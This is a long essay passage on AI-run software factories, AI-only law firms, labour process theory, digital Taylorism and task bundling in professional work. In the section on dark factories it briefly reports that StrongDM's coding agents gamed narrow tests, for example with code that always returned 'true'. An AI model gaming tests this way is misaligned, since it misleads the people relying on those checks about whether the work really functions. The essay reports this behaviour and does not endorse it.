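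Suppose the checkout page of an online shop crashes whenever a customer leaves a field blank. Monitoring software detects the crashes and adds an item to the queue, which also holds requests from managers, engineers and users. An agent takes the item, reproduces the crash, changes the code and runs the tests. Automated checks then look for security holes and anything else the change has broken. A person or a program reviews the change and decides whether to accept it. The factory releases accepted changes to customers and sends rejected ones back to an agent. Monitoring continues, and any new crash goes into the queue.

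Apart from human review, nearly every step in this process costs almost nothing. Dex Horthy, co-founder of HumanLayer, which sells tools for planning AI-written code, explained the problem in Heavybit's interview *The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*. A feature that takes two days might involve only three or four hours of coding, with the rest spent on meetings, planning, review and testing. AI cuts the coding to about twenty minutes, which shortens the whole job by only about a fifth, assuming two days means sixteen working hours.

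A factory owner who wants more than that has to speed up planning and checking. Planning gets harder in one respect, because fifty agents given a vague instruction can go wrong in fifty slightly different ways. Osmani therefore thinks an engineer's value now lies mostly in writing exact specifications. This is close to Taylor's separation of planning from doing, except that a machine follows the instructions.

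The need to check work limits how far the factory can run by itself. Osmani's rule is to give a loop only as much autonomy as somebody can easily and reliably verify. He thinks a nightly job that fixes one kind of untidy code and proposes one small change can run unattended, but one that changes the billing system can't, because a mistake there is expensive and the tests may miss it.

### Dark factories and lit ones

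Some car and electronics plants run with the lights off because only robots work there. The Japanese robot maker FANUC has run one since 2001. A "dark" software factory ships code that no human has read. In a "lit" one, agents write most of the code, but people read it before release wherever an error would be serious.

The best-known dark factory belongs to StrongDM, a security software company. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) says his team has banned people from writing or reviewing code. He suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI has room for improvement. His agents soon learned to cheat on narrow tests, for example by writing a program that always returned "true". The team responded by writing scenarios, which describe what a user wants to do, and often storing them where the coding agents cannot see them.

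An AI model then judges what fraction of simulated runs would probably satisfy the user. StrongDM thus treats quality as a rate to estimate from many trials, much as Shewhart's inspectors did with telephone parts. To run thousands of trials an hour, the team had agents build working imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs. Willison, who visited the three-person team in October 2025, writes in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026) that its demonstrations gave him a glimpse of one possible future. He finds the approach much less interesting if it really costs $20,000 a month per engineer.

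HumanLayer tried the same thing in July 2025 and gave up. Osmani reports that nobody looked at the code for about four months. According to Horthy's *Why Software Factories Fail* (2026), the attempt ended when the agents hit a problem they could not solve, however carefully the engineers prompted them. Somebody then had to search through months of unread code while users waited for the service to come back.

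Horthy blames the way AI companies train coding models. During training, a model attempts a programming problem and receives a reward if its code passes hidden tests. This process doesn't penalise code that works but will be hard to change later, because the problems caused by bad design appear months after the reward. StrongDM's scenarios could miss the same fault, since they measure how a program behaves, not how easy it is to modify.

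One company's experience is weak evidence, and Horthy concedes that no benchmark can yet prove his wider claim. He also sells an alternative to dark factories. As a counterexample, *Harness Engineering*, an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, cites a team at OpenAI that banned hand-typed code and after five months had a real product of more than a million lines. Five months is only slightly longer than Horthy's trial, so the example doesn't show what happens to such a product over several years.

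Few companies let agents produce software without any human review. At PostHog, which makes tools for tracking how people use software, agents write about 70 per cent of code changes and humans skim at least 80 per cent of those, according to its *Can software factories actually work?*. So at most about 14 per cent of all its changes are written by agents and not skimmed by a human.

HumanLayer went back to reading code, but it now tries to settle the main decisions before an agent starts. Osmani explains that an engineer can read a two-hundred-line plan quickly but needs much longer to work out the same decisions from two thousand lines of finished code.

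The last step in the process is a change in what people know. Osmani uses the term "comprehension debt" for the growing gap between how much code exists and how much of it anyone understands. Loy asks who will maintain software that nobody owns.

Jeannot also worries that in science, the agents that produce a result and the agents that check it will tend to share mistakes if they come from the same underlying model. De Prony's two workshops could catch each other's errors because different people did the sums. Jeannot doubts that human reviewers could do the checking instead, since no scientific community could evaluate ten times the current number of papers.

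### A law firm that charges £2 a letter

In May 2025 the SRA, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm it had approved to provide legal services purely through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court, which handles cases worth up to £10,000. A letter asking for payment costs £2 and filing a claim costs £50, according to LawFuel's *SRA Approves UK's First AI-Only Law Firm*. The Law Society Gazette reported that the company had five employees at the time.

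The system drafts letters, claim forms, replies to the other side's documents and a short written argument, and it prepares the bundle of papers for the trial. The Law Society of Scotland's *Authorising the algorithm* adds that the client approves every step and that an experienced litigator oversaw the early work. Garfield is therefore a lit factory, although the person at the review gate is usually a customer with no legal training. That customer can easily confirm the amount and date of a late payment, but will find it much harder to judge whether a reply to a counterclaim is any good.

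Garfield won its first court case in June 2026. Wandsworth County Court awarded about £7,000 to a freelancer whom a hospitality business had not paid for HR work, as the Law Society of Ireland's *First litigation win for AI law firm* (2026) reports. The business contested the claim and had its own lawyers. Borman, in *AI Law Firm Scores UK Courtroom First*, says Garfield handled all the work before the trial, including the exchange of evidence. The case shows that Garfield's process can succeed against a contested claim, though one win doesn't show how often its letters are wrong.

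Debt recovery suits this treatment for the same reasons that hernia repair suited Shouldice. The cases are alike, the firm acts only for claimants, and everyone can see whether the money arrives. It also fits the argument about demand, because many people have claims too small to justify a lawyer's fee. Garfield's co-founder, Philip Young, told Legal Futures that law firms had immediately seen that they could run many more small claims without hiring anyone (*SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*).

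In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second such firm, LawFairy, which analyses visa and citizenship routes. Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, writes that no other country's regulator has yet taken a similar approach. In November LawFairy completed its first case for a consumer, a Swiss national who obtained a UK visa, according to Rose (2026), in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*.

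### Is writing code manufacture at all?

Many programmers would say the comparison with mass production is wrong because machines took over software's manufacturing stage decades ago. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run, and copying those instructions for another million customers costs almost nothing. The work left for people is design, which means deciding exactly what the program should do in every situation. On this view, an AI agent that writes code is doing design work, so it has more in common with Ford's engineers than with his assembly line.

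In mass production, each unit costs v + F/Q. Ford accepted a high fixed cost F to lower the variable cost v of each car, so it needed an enormous volume Q. In software, v was always close to zero, and nearly all the cost was in F, the work of writing the program. AI lowers F, the opposite of what Ford did, so it becomes worthwhile to write a program for ten users, or for one. Griffith describes his wife, who does not program, having Claude write a script to index one of her books.

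The same is true of most knowledge work. A legal opinion or a mathematical proof has to be produced only once, and copying it is free. The companies that train AI models look much more like Ford, since they spread huge upfront costs over an enormous number of uses. Unlike Ford's single-purpose machines, though, the one they sell does thousands of jobs.

Loy partly accepts the objection. He grants that software has a long history of reusing components and that its progress has depended on solving new problems, which he distinguishes from making existing things cheaply. He sees AI as suddenly accelerating an industrialisation that open-source code and cloud computing had already begun.

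Osmani answers that programming has always moved up to higher levels of description, from the raw instructions of assembly language to C and then to languages that manage memory automatically. Specifications in English would be the next step, with the agent acting as the compiler. Willison notes that StrongDM has already published one of its programs as three specification documents with no code, for readers to give to their own agents.

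A compiler preserves the meaning of what the programmer wrote, which is why almost nobody reads its output. But an agent fills gaps in a specification with its own assumptions, as Osmani acknowledges. Until agents fill those gaps as reliably as a good engineer would, reading their code is a way to find out what they assumed.

The objection rules out industrialisation in one sense, that AI is turning programming into the repeated manufacture of a standard product. It leaves open whether AI is dividing design work into steps, separating the people who plan from the agents that carry out the plans, and making inspection a separate job. Software factories do all three, and PostHog criticises them for it. Its own engineers both decide what to build and build it, and PostHog thinks agents also make better design choices when they can see how customers use a product. PostHog has a commercial reason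 to say so, but Fujitsu reached much the same conclusion about its human programmers decades ago.

### One market or eight

Griffith admires Loy's essay but thinks it treats software as a single commodity. He divides it into eight markets and asks what currently limits production in each. Cheaper coding leads to a lot more software only where the cost of coding was the main limit.

| Market | What limits production now | Extra demand if coding gets cheap |
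|---|---|---|
| Companies' internal tools | Programmers' time | Strong |
| Personal and hobby software | Lack of coding skill | Strong |
| Games | Cost of art, sound and design as well as code | Strong |
| Research software | Researchers' time and training | Strong |
| Start-ups' first products | Time, money and founders' skills | Strong |
| Business software products | Number of customers and cost of winning them | Weak |
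| Government and charities | Procurement rules and fear of blame | Weak |
| Safety-critical systems | Certification and liability | None |

Cheaper code does not lead hospitals to buy more pacemakers. Companies do not need many more customer databases either, so the firms that sell them will use AI mainly to compete with each other.

Quality need not fall everywhere, as Loy's account implies. Griffith thinks it will rise in academic software, which is mostly written by graduate students in a hurry and is already so bad that AI can hardly make it worse. For internal tools, a throwaway program may be what the customer wants, because someone can generate a new dashboard if the old one breaks.

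Griffith's ratings are his own judgements, and he measures no elasticities. He uses a loose version of the paradox, in which people want more of something when it gets cheaper. Some of the five strong markets might fail the stricter test and end up with fewer hours of paid programming. His division is still more useful than a single forecast for "software", and it carries over to other professions. Small debt claims, like his internal tools, have a large backlog of work that was never worth a professional's fee. A company defending against a takeover bid, however, is unlikely to want three times as much legal advice because drafting got cheaper.

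## The case that the change is about control over professionals

Loy, Jeannot and Griffith all treat industrialisation as a matter of cost and output. Sociologists in the Marxist tradition think it is also a matter of power. An employer who splits up a job can pay less for most of the parts, and can also take over decisions the worker used to make, such as how to do the job and how long it should take. On this view, AI lets employers do to lawyers and programmers what Taylor did to machinists. Supporters call this approach labour process theory. The labour process is the work people actually do in the hours an employer has paid for.

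### From Marx to Braverman

Marx started by distinguishing finished work from the capacity to work, which he called labour power. A firm that hires a clerk for a month buys only that capacity and still has to turn it into finished work, whereas a firm that buys a ton of coal knows what it is getting. He thought that wages cover roughly what it costs workers to live, and that the employer keeps the value of whatever they produce beyond that.

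*Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) describes two ways of raising this surplus. Employers can lengthen the working day or speed up the work. Alternatively, machinery and the division of labour can make the goods that workers live on cheaper across the economy, so that wages take up less of each day's output. Many economists reject Marx's theory of value, but the point about the contract does not depend on it, because anyone who pays by the month has a reason to care how people spend the month.

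Adler notes that an earlier review found two accounts in Marx's writing of what happens to workers' skills, one in which they lose them and society splits into two classes, and another that is more complicated.

Braverman (1974) gave the bleaker account in *Labor and Monopoly Capital*. He had trained as a coppersmith in a Brooklyn naval shipyard and worked in steel plants before he became a publisher. He kept reading, sometimes in the same writer's work, that modern jobs required more and more education, but also that employers had divided them into operations so small that they bored workers. His explanation for this contradiction was deskilling, meaning here a fall in the skill that a job requires.

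Braverman did not object to breaking a task into steps. A tinsmith making one funnel draws it, cuts it out, rolls it and solders it. For a large batch, he makes a pattern, cuts out all the pieces and then rolls them all, which saves a lot of time. A bookkeeper with hundreds of bills to post does much the same, and both still know the whole job. According to Braverman, the capitalist gives each step permanently to a different person, which no worker would choose. Each person then earns only the wage that step requires, as in Babbage's pin works.

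Braverman quotes an account of American meatpacking in which employers had divided the butchering of an animal into more than thirty specialised jobs at twenty rates of pay, from 16 to 50 cents an hour. Work on the hide alone took nine positions.

Braverman argued that Taylor mattered because he took decisions away from workers. A machinist in 1880 chose how fast to run the lathe, how deep to cut and when to sharpen the tool. Taylor identified twelve such variables and spent 26 years testing them, in 30,000 to 50,000 recorded trials that used up more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel. He put the results into a slide rule that gave the best combination for each job. His machinists then had to follow instructions based on these tests instead of relying on their own experience.

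Braverman called this split between planning and doing the separation of conception from execution. He avoided the more common phrase "mental and manual labour" because employers can divide mental work in the same way. De Prony's calculators did only mental work and had no part in planning it.

Taylor was frank about this. When a congressional committee asked him why workers could not study their own jobs, he said a workman had "neither the time nor the money" to do it. He also wrote that his system would reach its full potential only when men "of smaller calibre and attainments" ran almost all the machines, because they were cheaper.

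Pig-iron loading at Bethlehem Steel shows how employers stood to gain from Taylor's methods. By Taylor's account, the labourer he chose went from loading 12.5 tons a day to 47.5, while his pay rose from $1.15 to $1.85. The labour cost of loading a ton fell from about 9 cents to 4. Only one man in eight could keep up the pace. Taylor later complained that employers cut bonuses like this one whenever the labour market let them.

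### Babbage's principle applied to a legal bill

The same logic applies to professionals. In a hypothetical legal matter that takes ten hours, two hours need an expert who costs $400 an hour, and a clerk who costs $80 an hour could do the other eight.

| Who does the work | Expert's hours | Clerk's hours | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 10 | 0 | $4,000 |
| Expert and clerk | 2 | 8 | $1,440 |
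| Expert and software | 2 | 0 | $800, plus a little for the software |

Handing work to the clerk saves $2,560, although nobody works any faster. Replacing the clerk with software saves at most another $640. So at least four-fifths of the total saving comes from dividing the work, even though the software eliminates the clerk's job. But a firm that never managed to use a clerk, perhaps because explaining each case took too long, gets nearly the whole $3,200 at once if the software needs less explaining.

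Checking the software's work can change the result, because each extra hour of the expert's time costs $400. If that work needs about an hour and 36 minutes more checking than the clerk's did, the clerk is cheaper again.

Whether a clerk or software does the rest, the expert has only two hours of work on each matter, so she needs five times as many matters to fill the same week. On Braverman's account, she has also lost some control over her work. While she did everything herself, only she knew how long a matter really took. Once the firm has turned eight of the ten hours into a written procedure, its managers can time that part, set a price for it and move it to another office.

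The figures don't show that anyone wanted this control, so an economist could accept all of them and say that the firm only wanted to cut costs. Labour process theorists mostly agree that profit is the motive. Qin and Cheon explain that employers seek control because they have paid for people's time and need to get enough work out of it.

The two explanations lead to different predictions when control costs the employer money. It did at Fujitsu's software factory, and the company ended up letting programmers do more of the design. This fits a modest version of the theory, in which employers take decisions away from workers when doing so is profitable. It fits less well with Braverman's view that the Babbage principle is the most powerful force shaping work under capitalism.

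### Digital Taylorism

Braverman died in 1976, before most office workers had a computer. The term "digital Taylorism", from Brown, Lauder and Ashton's *Education, Globalisation and the Knowledge Economy* (2008), carried his argument into the computer age. They interviewed managers and executives at large international companies in seven countries. While governments were telling young people that a knowledge economy would reward them for their education, the companies were trying to extract skilled employees' knowledge and write it into software that other people could use anywhere in the world.

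The comparison with manufacturing is fairly exact. Standard parts let a carmaker buy wheels and windscreens from different countries. Services had no equivalent of the drills and jigs that make this possible until software supplied one. Brown, Lauder and Ashton expected the change to happen faster than it had in factories, because the only equipment needed fits on a desk.

They expected it to divide graduates. Most managers and professionals would lose discretion, while a small group that drives the business forward would keep what they called "permission to think". One interview, at a financial services firm whose products already contained the banking knowledge that mattered, suggests how a company might come to see things this way. The global personnel director said the firm recruited branch staff for empathy and a liking for solving problems, because it could easily teach them its core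 products and processes.

Mechanical Taylorism needed a supervisor close by. Brown and Lauder, in *The great transformation in the global labour market*, point out that digital control can work from a distance because it is part of the software. For example, if a bank's software will not approve loans outside its lending rules, nobody has to watch the loan officer. Brown and Lauder describe the result as a power struggle within the middle classes, since the people who write the rules have much the same education as those who follow them.

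Their evidence is mostly what executives said about their plans, so it shows an intention to standardise professional work more clearly than how much discretion anyone lost. In 2008 the researchers thought the trend was still at its "craft stage". Companies' plans also differed, with some American and British firms aiming at short-term savings and others, especially in mainland Europe, trying to build up their abilities over several years.

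Brown later directed a larger study, summarised in the University of Bristol's *AI Targeting High-End Jobs* (2023). Between 2019 and 2023, twenty social scientists interviewed more than 500 people in over ten technology centres, including Silicon Valley, London, Singapore and Seoul. They concluded that most corporate AI projects were breaking up professional work in three ways. Companies automated decisions, standardised what remained so that it needed less judgement, and redistributed some of it to freelancers on online platforms. The researchers called this combination "cognitive capture".

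More than 250 of the people interviewed were corporate leaders, technologists, investors and AI scientists, so the study is again better evidence of what companies were trying to do than of what happened to their employees. It is also not an independent test of Brown's earlier idea. Many firms in Helsinki and Berlin, and a minority elsewhere, were exceptions that used AI to support professionals or improve less skilled jobs, for instance by helping firefighters assess risks. The same technology was available everywhere, so these differences must come from employers' choices or the conditions in which they made them.

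### Professionals who teach AI their jobs

Taylor wrote in *Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) that tradesmen's know-how was their main asset and that managers lacked much of it. He therefore made collecting it the first duty of management. A new industry now collects know-how from professionals. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

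AI companies use automatic tests to train coding models, but most professional work has no such tests. Nobody can check a financial analysis or an advertisement by running it. AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars getting professionals to write down, in detail, what counts as a good job, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them".

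One of the contractors in the article, who uses the name Katya, had moved from journalism to content marketing and then lost that work to AI. An AI called Melvin interviewed her, and Mercor then offered her a contract that required monitoring software on her computer. Several hundred people on the project were writing questions that users might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a long list of criteria for judging answers. One task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Katya never learned which company she was working for. She enjoyed the work and thought the pay was good, but the project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. The induction meeting for her next contract was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed.

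Rates vary widely. A Mercor listing described in InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) offered financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour to check how an AI model builds portfolios, assesses a client's attitude to risk and plans retirement withdrawals. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* also mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week. Mercor's total pay averages only about $133 per contractor per day, so most contractors must be working short hours or earning much less than the top rates.

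Mercor's arrangement closely resembles Taylor's, but its contractors sell their knowledge for a fee, while Taylor's machinists had no choice about the new instructions. A steelworks that studied its machinists also mainly changed its own shop. An AI company can sell what it learns from financial advisers to every firm in the business.

Taylor did not expect workers to help eliminate their own jobs. In his 1911 book he argued that management should decide the method, because the pig-iron gang would never have got rid of seven out of every eight of its own men. AI trainers have a similar conflict of interest but little chance to act on it together. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and new graduates with advanced degrees. A copywriter who turns the work down protects nobody's job, because another will accept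 it.

The contractors can hand over only what they can put into words. A list of criteria captures some of what makes an advertisement work, but a good copywriter probably relies on tacit knowledge too. Mercor's payroll shows that AI companies value the contractors' expertise highly, but it is weaker evidence that their models have absorbed it.

### Monitoring, orders to use AI, and machine drafts

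The most detailed study of software that supervises salaried professionals is *Digital Taylorism in China's e-commerce industry* (Liu, 2022). It examines a company Liu calls DigiBuy, which has more than 10,000 full-time staff and whose programmers usually have degrees from well-known universities. Liu drew on 34 long interviews and about three months of observation in 2020. Programmers started with a meeting at ten in the morning and often finished at nine or ten at night. The company's software set each person's targets and evaluated their performance, and everyone had to have the company's messaging program on their own phone.

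Managers could also see everyone's schedule. A business analyst whom Liu calls Fiona said that when the tools helped her finish early, "there will always be another assignment waiting for you". Other employees said that managers responded to automation by making teams smaller. This matches Marx's account of employers increasing the pace of work, although Liu doesn't claim that DigiBuy is typical. Employees also saw benefits in the technology. Chris, for example, said that automation freed him from repetitive tasks and let him do more meaningful ones.

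Employers have also begun to tell professionals to use AI. One software firm ordered its developers to double their output with it, and a team at OpenAI banned hand-typed code. Such orders take away a decision about method, as Taylor's slide rule did. It matters who gives the order, though, because a small team like StrongDM's that bans hand-written code for itself is following its own rule and still decides what to build.

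Translation has been going through a similar change for longer. In post-editing, a translator corrects a machine's draft instead of translating the original, and agencies usually pay less per word for it. If an agency pays 10 cents a word for translation and 6 cents for post-editing (again, invented figures), the translator has to work two-thirds faster to earn the same hourly income. This may be easy if the draft is good, but correcting a poor draft can take longer than translating from scratch, and the translator bears that risk. *Digital Taylorism*, from the bibliography For Work / Against Work, lists a 2020 article on the subject by Joss Moorkens, "A tiny cog in a large machine".

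Post-editing does not fit the simple version of Babbage's principle well. In the legal example, the expert keeps her $400 rate for the two hours that need her. The post-editor still has to know both languages well enough to notice a subtle mistake, yet her rate falls. If her hourly income falls too, weaker bargaining power is probably a better explanation than lower skill requirements. The agency now has a draft that it can offer to many translators, so each of them withholds less by refusing the job.

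### The criticisms of Braverman

Many readers have accused Braverman of idealising craft. His baseline is a tinsmith or machinist who controlled the whole job, but plenty of nineteenth-century workers were labourers or servants who controlled very little. The same problem arises with professionals. Junior lawyers followed partners' instructions long before those instructions were put into software, so a fair comparison has to start from the jobs they actually had.

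Braverman expected to be accused of nostalgia and answered the charge in his introduction, according to Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025). He wanted workers to understand and direct modern technology, not to bring back the old workshops. His successors take the same position. Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* has the subtitle "The Collective Worker and the Reunification of Labor", and Qin and Cheon suggest designing computer systems that reunite conception and execution. This is a good reply, but it doesn't settle how much control most workers had to lose, which matters for any claim about decline.

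Critics have also complained that the workers in Braverman's book are passive. He describes what managers planned but says much less about what happened when employees resisted, as the men at the Watertown Arsenal did. In response, labour process theorists changed the theory in the late 1970s and 1980s, as Qin and Cheon recount.

Andrew Friedman argued that managers can choose between "direct control", with close supervision and little discretion, and "responsible autonomy", which gives workers some freedom so that they use their initiative for the firm. Richard Edwards distinguished personal control by a boss, technical control through machinery, and bureaucratic control through rules, job grades and promotion. Michael Burawoy studied a machine shop where workers made a game of beating their quotas. He thought the game won their consent, since they enjoyed it and worked harder for the company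 as they played.

These ideas fit professional work better than the idea of control by stopwatch does. Law firms and universities have mostly relied on responsible autonomy and the hope of promotion, and Burawoy would probably see something familiar in programmers who compete over how many AI agents they can run at once. But the theory has become harder to test, because if every freedom that managers grant counts as a subtler kind of control, tighter and looser supervision both confirm it. Narrower questions are easier to answer, such as whether employees can overrule the software and who writes the criteria for good work.

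Professionals also face their own obstacles to resistance. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, a study of cancer specialists using AI, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) point out that some medical subspecialties have only 200 to 300 people in the United States. These specialists are widely scattered, and anyone who protests risks their reputation.

The objection about new skills is probably the most serious. In 1960 the economists Clark Kerr and John Dunlop argued, with colleagues, that new technology requires rising levels of skill and responsibility. Later critics said that Braverman had focused on deskilling and neglected reskilling. Osmani's engineers now have to write specifications exact enough for fifty agents to follow, a skill that AI has made more valuable.

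Braverman's defenders reply that optimism about new technology tends to hide what is happening to most jobs, as La Vie des idées (2023) argues in a French review of the book. Braverman never denied that some people gain. He thought the division of labour concentrated knowledge in a few people, whose time became extremely valuable, and left the rest with work that anyone could do. His prediction is about how many people end up in each group, which depends on demand as well as technology. In the invented legal example, the expert needs five times as many matters to stay fully employed. If cheaper legal work brings in that many, the firm needs as many experts as before, but it still has no work for the clerk because software does the other eight hours.

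## The case that professional work resists standardisation

Babbage's principle saves money on a legal bill only if somebody can separate the two hours that need an expert from the other eight. Many professionals doubt that anyone could divide their own work this way without making it worse. They say that much of what they know is unwritten, that clients often can't say what they want, that the parts of the job depend on each other, and that somebody has to answer for the result.

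Professionals used to have a simpler argument, that their work was too hard for machines. That argument no longer holds. By late 2026 AI models were finishing programming tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and they had proved famous mathematical conjectures, well beyond the combinatorics problem that Claude solved for Donald Knuth. Mathematics suits AI partly because a conjecture is an exact statement and a computer can check a proof step by step. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, has developed the case for professional work in most detail, and his argument doesn't rely on difficulty. According to the notes for *The One Thing That Could Decide If AI Takes Your Job*, an episode of the podcast *Capitalisn't* about his work, he expects the messiest jobs to survive, whether or not they are the hardest.

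### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." In an earlier book he described a medical student learning to read chest X-rays. At first the student sees only the heart and ribs, and the experts seem to be making up the rest. After some weeks of looking at new cases and listening to the experts, the student begins to see the lungs, and then the signs of disease in them.

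Taylor could put his machinists' knowledge on a slide rule, but if a doctor can't explain how she recognises a diseased lung, no manager can write instructions for a lower-paid worker to follow. Programmers faced the same obstacle for decades because they also had to write down the rules.

Machine learning gets round this obstacle by learning from examples. *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms*, a review of research on professional firms by Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues (2026), explains one common method. People go through contracts and label the break clauses, which let one side end the agreement early. The program then finds patterns that the labelled sentences share, without being told what a break clause looks like. Polanyi's student learned in much the same way. The professionals who write ideal answers for Mercor also pass on more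 than their lists of criteria contain, because a good answer includes choices that its writer couldn't explain.

But the knowledge the program learns is also tacit. As Faulconbridge and colleagues point out, an accountant can see which transactions the software has marked as suspicious, but not why it chose them or which ones it nearly chose. An accounting firm that buys the software gets cheap, fairly consistent results but no method it could teach its staff. Taylor's instruction cards gave workers such a method, but the firm can still produce audits in bulk without one.

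AI can't learn from examples where none exist. In a letter excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Luis Garicano career advice* (2026), Garicano argues that AI makes codified knowledge cheap but barely touches local knowledge, which creates more of the value in messy jobs. An AI might know how to redesign a production process, but it can't walk round the factory and persuade a reluctant manager to accept the change. Garicano understates how much uncodified skill AI can learn, since it can read X-rays. His point about local knowledge is stronger, because people keep some of what they know to themselves to protect their bargaining power, as he writes in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. Firms that let AI agents read their messages and listen to their meetings will capture some of this knowledge, but people will probably say less when they know an agent is listening.

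### Working out what the client needs

Clients usually bring a professional a worry, which somebody has to turn into a problem with a possible solution. In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott divided professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. If a woman has lost her job, for example, her lawyer first decides whether this is a discrimination case, a contract dispute or not a legal matter at all (diagnosis). If the rules don't settle what to do next, the lawyer has to reason it out (inference). Finally, the lawyer writes a letter or goes to court (treatment).

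Factory methods work best on treatment, because by then somebody has decided what kind of case it is. Garfield's customers have already made the diagnosis themselves, since they know that somebody owes them money. Diagnosis is close to what Drucker called defining the task, and the software factories struggled with it most.

AI has made it easier to find out what clients want, because drafts now cost very little and clients often find it easier to say what is wrong with a draft than to describe what they need. A team with today's coding agents could probably show the Los Angeles police a rough working version of their system within days and ask what was wrong with it.

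A model can also ask the client questions, but it may miss what the client leaves out. Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu spent time at a customer service firm in Hangzhou, China, that had used a specialised AI model for two years. The firm still needed human agents to recognise what customers did not say openly and to avoid conversations likely to end up on social media. This is one firm's experience, and a newer model might do better.

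Better models are less likely to help when people want different things. Garicano gives the example of a building contract that requires completion by March but doesn't cover what happens when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. Somebody needs the authority to settle what the contract leaves open, and the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore called this authority residual decision rights. An AI could suggest a sensible order of work, but the plumber still has to accept it. Garicano thinks people accept decisions they dislike when the process looks fair and the person who decided can be held to account.

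### Weak and strong bundles

Economists call the set of tasks in a job a "bundle". Many forecasts of AI's effect on employment count how many of those tasks AI can do. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, think this is incomplete, because employers pay for whole jobs. They model a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. AI may assist a person who still does both, or it may do its task alone and leave the person with the other. The bundle is weak if separating the tasks costs little, and strong if it costs a lot.

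Suppose a legal matter takes six hours of drafting and four hours of advice (invented figures again). With AI's help, the lawyer drafts in two hours, so the matter takes her six hours in total. If AI does the drafting alone, she spends four hours on advice, plus h hours explaining the case to the AI and reading what it produces. This is faster than drafting with AI's help only if h is less than two. If her advice is worse because she didn't work through the documents herself, the time she needs to catch up also counts towards h. Better models reduce both the two hours and h, so whether handing over the drafting saves time depends on which falls faster.

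When a job's tasks are weakly bundled, AI takes over some of them and the job narrows. Employment then falls if demand doesn't grow enough to offset the saved labour, the same condition that decides whether Jevons's paradox holds. When the tasks are strongly bundled, the worker gets more done but still sells the whole service and keeps most of the revenue.

Garicano gives three reasons why separating tasks can be expensive. First, people may not know in advance which tasks a case will need. A senior manager at the Hangzhou firm said that constantly switching between AI and people would make coordination too expensive. Second, doing one task can make a person better at another. A radiologist, for example, reads a scan better after talking to the patient. Third, when AI drafts a document and a person signs it, it can be hard to tell who caused a mistake.

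Whether professional work can be standardised also depends on how people use AI. Faulconbridge and colleagues describe a distinction that earlier researchers drew between "centaurs", who give AI a separate piece of work such as summarising a set of documents, and "cyborgs", who mix their own work with AI's sentence by sentence. A centaur's summary could become a step on a production line, but an email written by a cyborg could not, because there is no point at which one worker finishes and another starts.

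Garicano's best example of a weak bundle is the travel agent. American employment of travel agents is more than 60 per cent below its dot-com peak, because customers could easily book without one. The agents who remain plan elaborate trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025. Garicano concludes that automation left them with the strong part of the job. However, some of the rise may have come from the lowest-paid agents leaving, which would raise the average even if nobody's pay changed.

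Accountants are his example of a strong bundle. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated a 94 per cent probability that computers would automate accounting and auditing. The United States still has about 1.6 million accountants and auditors, and its Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that their number will grow by 5 per cent by 2034, while the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks will fall by 6 per cent.

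This theory can easily explain any outcome after the fact, because any job that survived can be called a strong bundle. Garicano's three reasons give it some predictive content, but there is little good research on which bundles will survive, according to the summary of a July 2026 talk (Markus' Academy, *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs*, 2026).

Bundles of tasks can also weaken, as when interchangeable parts separated assembly from skilled filing. AI could similarly weaken the bundles in professional work by carrying the details of a case from one person to the next. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that AI can change which tasks make up a job without automating any of them, just by reducing the context lost between tasks. In his model, bundling can also protect the top job while eliminating the less expert role beneath it, which is roughly what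 the forecasts for accountants and clerks imply. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) adds that firms have less reason to avoid a hand-off once AI has made the waiting worker cheaper.

In Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, the economist Noah Smith reads the theory as predicting that strongly bundled work will resist automation only until AI gets extremely good. Once AI can do the whole job, strongly bundled jobs might disappear faster than weakly bundled ones, because there would be no task left for a person to keep.

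### Who answers for the result

Only people with a professional licence may perform certain acts, such as signing an audit or prescribing a drug. They must pass the profession's exams to get the licence, and the profession can revoke it. Clients can also sue a professional whose careless work harms them. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The judge faulted them for failing to check ChatGPT's work and for standing by the citations when the court questioned them, but did not object to lawyers using AI.

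Garicano argues that AI can't take on this role, because nobody can sue an AI and a company can't show that it has changed course by firing one. The courts, registries and licensing bodies that let people hold each other to account took centuries to build, and no equivalent exists for AI. He accepts that AI could in principle come to be held accountable in the same way.

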